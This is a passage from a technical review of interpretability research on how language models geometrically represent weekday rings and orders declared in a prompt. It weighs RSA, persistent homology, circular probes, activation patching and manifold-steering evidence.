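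David and Fomin say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use persistent homology to detect topology in language models, apart from work on bulk representations, by which they presumably mean large clouds of activations from many texts. *Hidden Holes* (2024) counted the holes in such clouds to track how the clouds' complexity changed during training. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) also applied persistent homology to language models' activations. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, by Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, followed topological features from layer to layer.

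Researchers had already looked for a particular ring in small transformers. Tang and colleagues trained models to add numbers modulo a prime, which works like addition on a clock face, and applied persistent homology to up to 197 vectors, one for each number. The longest loop's lifetime rose from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the models began to solve new problems correctly. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) used the method on similar models to check that a loop in a principal-component plot was not an artefact of the projection. But these models learned only arithmetic, so whether they count as language models depends on the definition.

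*Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, an undated web page that seems to be from around the start of 2026, comes closer to a counterexample. It describes an attempt to find the weekday circle in GPT-2 automatically. The method grouped related features and gave each group a "ring score" based on its longest loop, but it did not recover the weekdays. Several groups had statistically significant ring scores but no apparent cyclic meaning, and the features in one responded mostly to the first letters of a text. The page suggests too little text or an unsuitable set of features as possible causes of the failure.

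The claim to be first is therefore too broad as worded. The new part appears to be detecting a loop among the centroids of a few items whose order exists only in the prompt.

### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, modified RSA to emphasise which items are neighbours. David and Fomin cite this work in support of their loop test but don't report results from it. It transforms each distance $d$ using a lower threshold $l$ and an upper threshold $u$:

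$$\text{GT}_{l,u}(d)=\begin{cases}0 & d\le l\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & l<d<u\\[6pt] 1 & d\ge u\end{cases}$$

Distances below a lower threshold $l$ all count as zero, and distances above an upper threshold $u$ all count as equally large. Researchers then compare the transformed matrices as in ordinary RSA. Lin and Kriegeskorte argue that noise makes very small distances unreliable, and that differences among very large ones may vary between individuals without affecting what the brain computes. In brain scans and simulated networks, their method identified corresponding regions and layers as well as ordinary RSA did.

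How well it would detect a near-equidistant ring depends on how the researcher sets the thresholds. With $l$ at 50% and $u$ at 90% of the largest distance, days one, two and three steps apart on a flat ring have transformed distances of 0, 0.75 and 1. On the near-equidistant ring, every distance becomes 1, so the transformed distances no longer show a ring. If the thresholds are instead percentiles of the measured distances, they fall within the narrow range of those distances, and the two rings look much alike again.

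Ignoring large distances can make a ring harder to distinguish from a line. If we record only whether two weekdays are neighbours, the ring and the line differ in a single pair, Monday and Sunday, and the correlation between the two patterns is 0.89. When all the distances count, the Spearman correlation is 0.62. Whether a path closes is a topological question, but with seven items, much of the evidence comes from the long distances.

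### Circular probes

A circular probe is a linear map from an activation to a point on a circle. If $x_j$ is an activation for the day at position $p_j$ in the week, the researcher chooses a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_j\left\lVert Wx_j+b-\begin{pmatrix}\cos(2\pi p_j/7)\\ \sin(2\pi p_j/7)\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert^2$$

The probe has the same weaknesses as the projections that Tiblias and colleagues fitted. The circle it finds may account for little of the variance, and the probe can fit seven centroids perfectly in any order.

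Leaving out a whole day when fitting the probe is a much stronger test than trying the probe on new prompts. New prompts don't solve the second problem, because their activations fall into the same seven clusters. A probe fitted to six days puts the seventh in the right place if the ring is flat. On the near-equidistant ring, the smallest probe that fits the other six exactly puts the seventh a tenth of a radius from the centre, on the wrong side.

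David and Fomin list a circular probe among four independent measures that agree with RSA, but they report no result for the probe. Their appendix cites the circles found by Engels and colleagues. Those circles followed the ordinary calendar, so they can't confirm a ring in an order declared in a prompt.

David and Fomin also mention a method that doesn't need position labels. *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (2009) describes how to find a prominent loop with a variant of persistent homology and then give every point an angle that changes smoothly around the loop. A researcher could then compare those angles with the declared order. This would be a fairer test than a probe fitted to that order, because the order would play no part in finding the loop.

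### What the models' answers add

Unlike the other measures, the models' answers don't come from centroids. Across the eight models, the imposed RSA score had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with how often a model correctly named the next item in the declared order. David and Fomin interpret this as evidence that the geometry reflects what a model can do with the order.

Answers to one-step questions are weak evidence about shape. For six of the seven days, the next day is the same whether the order is a line or a ring. A model could also answer all seven by looking up the next entry in the prompt, without representing a ring. Gemma-12B, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B answered every one-step question correctly, although their imposed scores on the weekdays ranged from 0.67 to 0.87.

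A model can also represent concepts in a ring without doing well on tasks that involve them. Engels and colleagues found circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2, but the model had only trivial accuracy on their calendar questions.

### How independent are the checks?

The correlations of 0.93 and 0.83 also measure rank agreement, but across eight models rather than pairs of days. They show that models with higher RSA scores tend to have cleaner plots and better answers, but not that any model's centroids form a flat ring.

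Differences in general ability could produce much of this agreement. On the weekdays, five of the eight models had imposed scores of at least 0.60, and the other three had 0.31 or less. A measure that put the same five models ahead of the same three, but ranked the models at random within each group, would have an average correlation of 0.71 with the RSA score, not far below the 0.83 for behaviour.

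David and Fomin acknowledge that the two correlations are not independent of the trend with model size, but size alone doesn't explain them. Using the sizes in the models' names, the rank correlation between size and the imposed weekday score is only about 0.47, mainly because the small Gemma models outscore larger ones from other families. Model family and training probably matter too. A researcher could avoid these differences by making comparisons within one model, for example by testing whether the scrambles with the highest RSA scores in Gemma-31B also have the fewest crossings and the most accurate answers.

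The other measures overlap because they all depend on the same distances. The 21 straight-line distances between seven centroids fix their arrangement apart from its position, rotation and reflection, so these distances alone determine the principal-component plot, the participation ratio and the lifetimes of the loops. The measures still add information that the RSA score lacks, because they use the sizes of the distances. But if the activation at the last token represented the upcoming answer, or each day's place in the prompt's list, all these measures would describe the arrangement of answers or list places.

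Computing each measure from a separate set of prompts would prevent one unusual set from affecting them all. Any effect that every prompt shares, such as the order of the days in the list, would remain. Ruling that out requires changing the design of the prompts, for example by using the shuffled pairs suggested earlier.

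## Does the model use the geometry that RSA reports?

Gemma-31B identifies the weekday in a question and applies whichever order the prompt gives, but no experiment has shown that it uses the distances between the days to do this. RSA and the other geometric measures describe activations without changing them. To find out what an activation does, a researcher has to alter it and see whether the model's answer changes.

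### Swapping one day for another

Activation patching replaces one activation with another partway through a model's run, then lets the remaining layers run. Suppose the prompt gives the every-other-day order (Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday) and asks which day is one step after Monday. At one layer, the researcher replaces the activation at the word "Monday" with the activation for Friday. If the later layers take the day from that activation and apply the order in the prompt, the model answers Sunday. If they apply the ordinary week, it answers Saturday. If they don't use the activation, it still answers Wednesday.

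David and Fomin ran this test with two scrambled orders and all 42 ordered pairs of different weekdays. Gemma-31B always answered with the day that follows the substituted day in the prompt's order, whether the prompt declared a scrambled order or used the natural one. Its answers matched the successor in the other order at only about the chance rate of 1 in 7 (0.14). Since every answer was correct for the order in the prompt, these matches must come from days that have the same successor in both orders, not from the other order's influence.

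Two controls rule out simpler explanations. A random vector of the same length, written in the same place, produced the substituted day's successor only 14% of the time, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result. (A swap with no effect would score 0, because two different days never have the same successor. The random vector presumably erased the day and left the model guessing.)

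The wrong-slot control writes the substituted day's activation one token away from the weekday. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, this still changed the answer, so the model could pick up the day from the wrong token. About 45% of the way through the layers, only a swap at the weekday itself changed the answer. David and Fomin think that between these depths the model ties the day to its place in the declared order. They ran the control at only two of the layers where the swap was effective, so they can't locate the change more precisely.

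They also swapped the number of steps in the question, using only questions the model answered correctly for both numbers. Gemma-12B and Gemma-31B then always gave the answer for the new number, and Qwen-27B did so 96% of the time.

Swapping weekdays gave mixed results in smaller models. These are the shares of answers that followed the order in the prompt, each at the layer where the swap worked best:

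| Model | Declared order in prompt | Natural order in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-12B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the three models with perfect scores passed the wrong-slot control at a deep layer. In the others, the swap worked only at early layers. Gemma-E2B scored 0.00, which is the score a swap with no effect would produce.

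Qwen-9B's RSA scores for weekdays were higher for the natural order than for the declared order, yet 89% of its patched answers followed the declared order. A model can evidently apply a declared order even when its activations are not arranged to match it at the token and layer where David and Fomin measured RSA.

### What the swap leaves open

David and Fomin conclude that the model computes the answer rather than looking it up. Their result rules out a fixed table of successors in the weights, since the answer changes with the prompt. But the model could still answer this, or any other one-step question, by copying the next name from the declared list. To do that, it has to recognise Friday but doesn't need to represent how far Friday is from any other day.

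The swap also replaces the whole activation, including everything outside the ring. Friday's activation would identify Friday whether the seven days formed a flat ring, a near-equidistant ring or no ring, so all three arrangements could pass the test.

The main RSA scores come from the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers. The swap changes the weekday token instead, so it does not directly alter the arrangement those scores describe. In Gemma-31B, the deepest layer at which the swap passed the wrong-slot control was 45% of the way through. At the weekday token, RSA still favoured the natural order when the prompt declared another one. So the model answered in the declared order after a change to a token where the days seemed to be in their natural order, although the RSA measurement may come from a different layer from the swap. *Emergent Causal-Geometric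 Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) treats changes to input tokens and changes to the final token as separate interventions in tasks on months, weekdays and clock times, and the same separation would help here.

David and Fomin acknowledge that their test doesn't show that the ring is the part of the activation that matters. They did not try to move activations along the ring, and note that a linear displacement can't go round a cycle. If adding a fixed vector $v$ moved every day to the next one, adding it seven times would return to the start. Then $7v=0$, so $v=0$ and nothing would move. Moving activations round the ring therefore requires a rotation or a curved path.

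### Taking several steps at once

Questions about several steps give indirect evidence about whether the model uses distances. When Gemma-31B had to answer immediately, it answered every one-step question correctly, but its accuracy over one to six steps was 0.57, which implies about 0.48 for two to six steps. Qwen-27B scored 0.44 overall, or about 0.33 for two to six steps. When the prompt told the models to work through the order one step at a time, Gemma scored 1.00 and Qwen 0.99. Both were near perfect on the ordinary week at every step count without written reasoning, so they can count several days ahead in a familiar order.

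A model that used the ring as a metric map should do better on the declared order. It would move $k$ steps from any starting day by rotating about $51k$ degrees, so five steps would take one operation, just as one does. If the model instead had to find each successor in turn, each step would depend on the previous one, and all of them would have to fit within a limited number of layers. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew and recovered when the models wrote out each step, which fits successive lookups better than a single rotation.

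This is only moderate evidence against a metric map. Pretraining gives a model plenty of practice at counting through the ordinary week but none at counting through a new scramble, so it might form a good ring for the new order and still have no means of rotating activations around it. It could also use the ring only to find neighbours. The wrong answers would be more informative than the accuracy, because if the model rotated by slightly the wrong angle, most of its errors should be days next to the correct one in the declared order. David and Fomin report only the accuracy.

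When the models could reason freely, Gemma-31B again scored 1.00 and Qwen-27B scored 0.89. In all nine of its failures, Qwen-27B ran out of space while repeatedly reconsidering whether the declared order starts at position 0 or 1, so at least in its written reasoning, it was counting places in a list.

### A ring that the calculation bypasses

A model can have a ring for weekdays or months and answer multi-step questions about them correctly without moving around the ring. Llama-3.1-8B has clear rings for both, and it answers 92% of weekday questions and 82% of month questions correctly when the number of steps is at most one full cycle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it gets the answers by ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

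They tested this with a narrower kind of patching that replaces only the few directions carrying the result of a calculation. When they transferred the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Across such transfers, it gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. Transfers in the other direction, from a month question into an addition, produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114) and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although both correspond to March and would be the same point on a ring of twelve months.

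The directions that carried the sum formed circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers to weekday and month questions by adjusting these circles, using directions they had found from additions alone. They had to scale the change up tenfold, so other features probably contribute too.

Information about the answer was present at the last token by layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a ring of answers there until layers 22 to 25. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so David and Fomin's rule of measuring three quarters of the way through would select layer 24. A high RSA score at that layer could reflect a ring that the model forms after it has done the calculation.

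The ring may still have a function, such as helping later layers turn the result into a word. It is also unclear whether Gemma-31B handles declared orders in a similar way. If the prompt contains a numbered list, the model could add the number of steps to a list position, but nobody has tested this.

### Moving along the curve or straight across

To test whether shape matters, a researcher can move an activation gradually from one day to another along different paths. Wurgaft and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B with the curves described earlier, one through the average activation for each answer and one through the average output probabilities. If $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the centroids for two answers, and the fitted curve $s(u)$ passes through them at positions $u_a$ and $u_b$, the two paths are

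$$\text{straight: }(1-t)\,c_a+t\,c_b\qquad\text{curved: }s\big((1-t)\,u_a+t\,u_b\big)$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. They placed 50 points along each path, substituted each point for the activation at the last token of 16 prompts, and recorded the average output probabilities. They call movement along the curve manifold steering.

Along the curve, the probability moved steadily from one day to the next, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it tended to jump between days that are not neighbours. In some cases, unrelated words near the midpoint had more probability than any single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones. For output probabilities $p$ and the nearest point $q$ on the output curve, the distance is

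$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

Added up along each path, the average distances were:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight across |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve produced more normal outputs in every task, by a factor of about 2.8 on average. But the method partly builds in the order of the outputs from Monday to Thursday. The curve passes exactly through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to name those days along the way. A curve drawn through a near-equidistant ring, or through seven unrelated points, would pass through the days in the same order. A curve through the same centroids in the wrong order would be a useful control.

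The two methods also changed different amounts of the activation. Manifold steering edited only the first 64 principal components of each prompt's activation and kept the rest, while the straight path replaced the whole activation. Some of the gap in the table could therefore come from losing the prompt's information outside those 64 components, rather than from the straightness of the path.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a sequence of outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and could use 32 dimensions. For weekdays, the path it found matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were only 0.47 and 0.24. Because the search did not have to pass through the centroids, this is better evidence that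 activations near the curve produce the intermediate answers. However, the experiment still concerns a curve of answers at layer 28 of 32, where little calculation remains.

### Later tests of steering

*Spokes, not a Ring* repeated the steering at an earlier stage and found the step-like changes in output described above. It also measured how much a tiny change in the weekday's layer-2 activation affects the activation seven eighths of the way through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of changes along the ring was 3.7 times as large between the days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. With the prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues, the ratio in Llama was 3.6. The regions where changes had little effect extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

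This suggests that the early layers treat the ring as seven separate states, each of which tolerates some error. Within the region around a state, the exact distance to another day has little effect on the model's later computation. The pattern was weaker but still present when *Spokes, not a Ring* excluded weekday names from the output, so it isn't only a result of the model having seven words to choose from. The study cautions that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces, and that colours or other continuous concepts may behave differently.

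Steering at the weekday token in Llama produced the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering at the answer position had no effect until layer 18 and then became increasingly effective. This agrees with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the model combines its inputs at layer 18. It also means that Wurgaft and colleagues were steering the result of the calculation rather than its input.

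Another experiment tested whether positions between two days on the weekday ring encode the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* moved the weekday activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A shift of the same size in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, changed the predicted time by one to two hours. Llama represents the time of day, but not as a position on the weekday ring.

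Another follow-up found that a curve through the centroids isn't always the best path. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, trained a network to find paths on the same four tasks from differences between the model's outputs, without giving it the order of the days. Its paths kept the outputs closer to normal than existing methods did, by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months. The method did worse on letters and ages. They note that this comparison is uneven too, because their method replaced the whole activation while the others changed only 64 components. They claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth curve can be learned, not that a true one exists in the activations.

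Curvature should matter most for days that are far apart. On a flat ring of seven, the curved path between neighbours is only 3% longer than the straight one, but between days three steps apart it is 38% longer. *PersonaManifold* (2026) similarly found that the curved and straight paths between personas nearly coincided for some pairs and diverged for others, and that the ratio of their lengths indicated where curved steering would help. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found in artificial data that the advantage of a non-linear method grew with the curvature.

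Numbers give better evidence than weekdays that curvature matters, because the values in between are meaningful and an intermediate prediction can be checked against a definite target. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model from predicting numbers centred on 300 towards numbers centred on 700, with a standard deviation of 100. On the straight path, the predictions were much too spread out by the time their centre reached 500, whereas along the curve they kept roughly the right spread.

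None of these studies steered along an order declared in the prompt. The closest case is a five-by-five grid of unrelated nouns, which Llama had to learn from a random walk of 2,048 words. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface through the 25 centroids and steered along one axis of the grid at a time. The model's predictions moved to a different row while staying in the same column, or the reverse. So steering can work on a layout that exists only in the context. But the researchers gave the surface the true grid coordinates and made it pass through every centroid, so this result too could partly reflect how they built the path.
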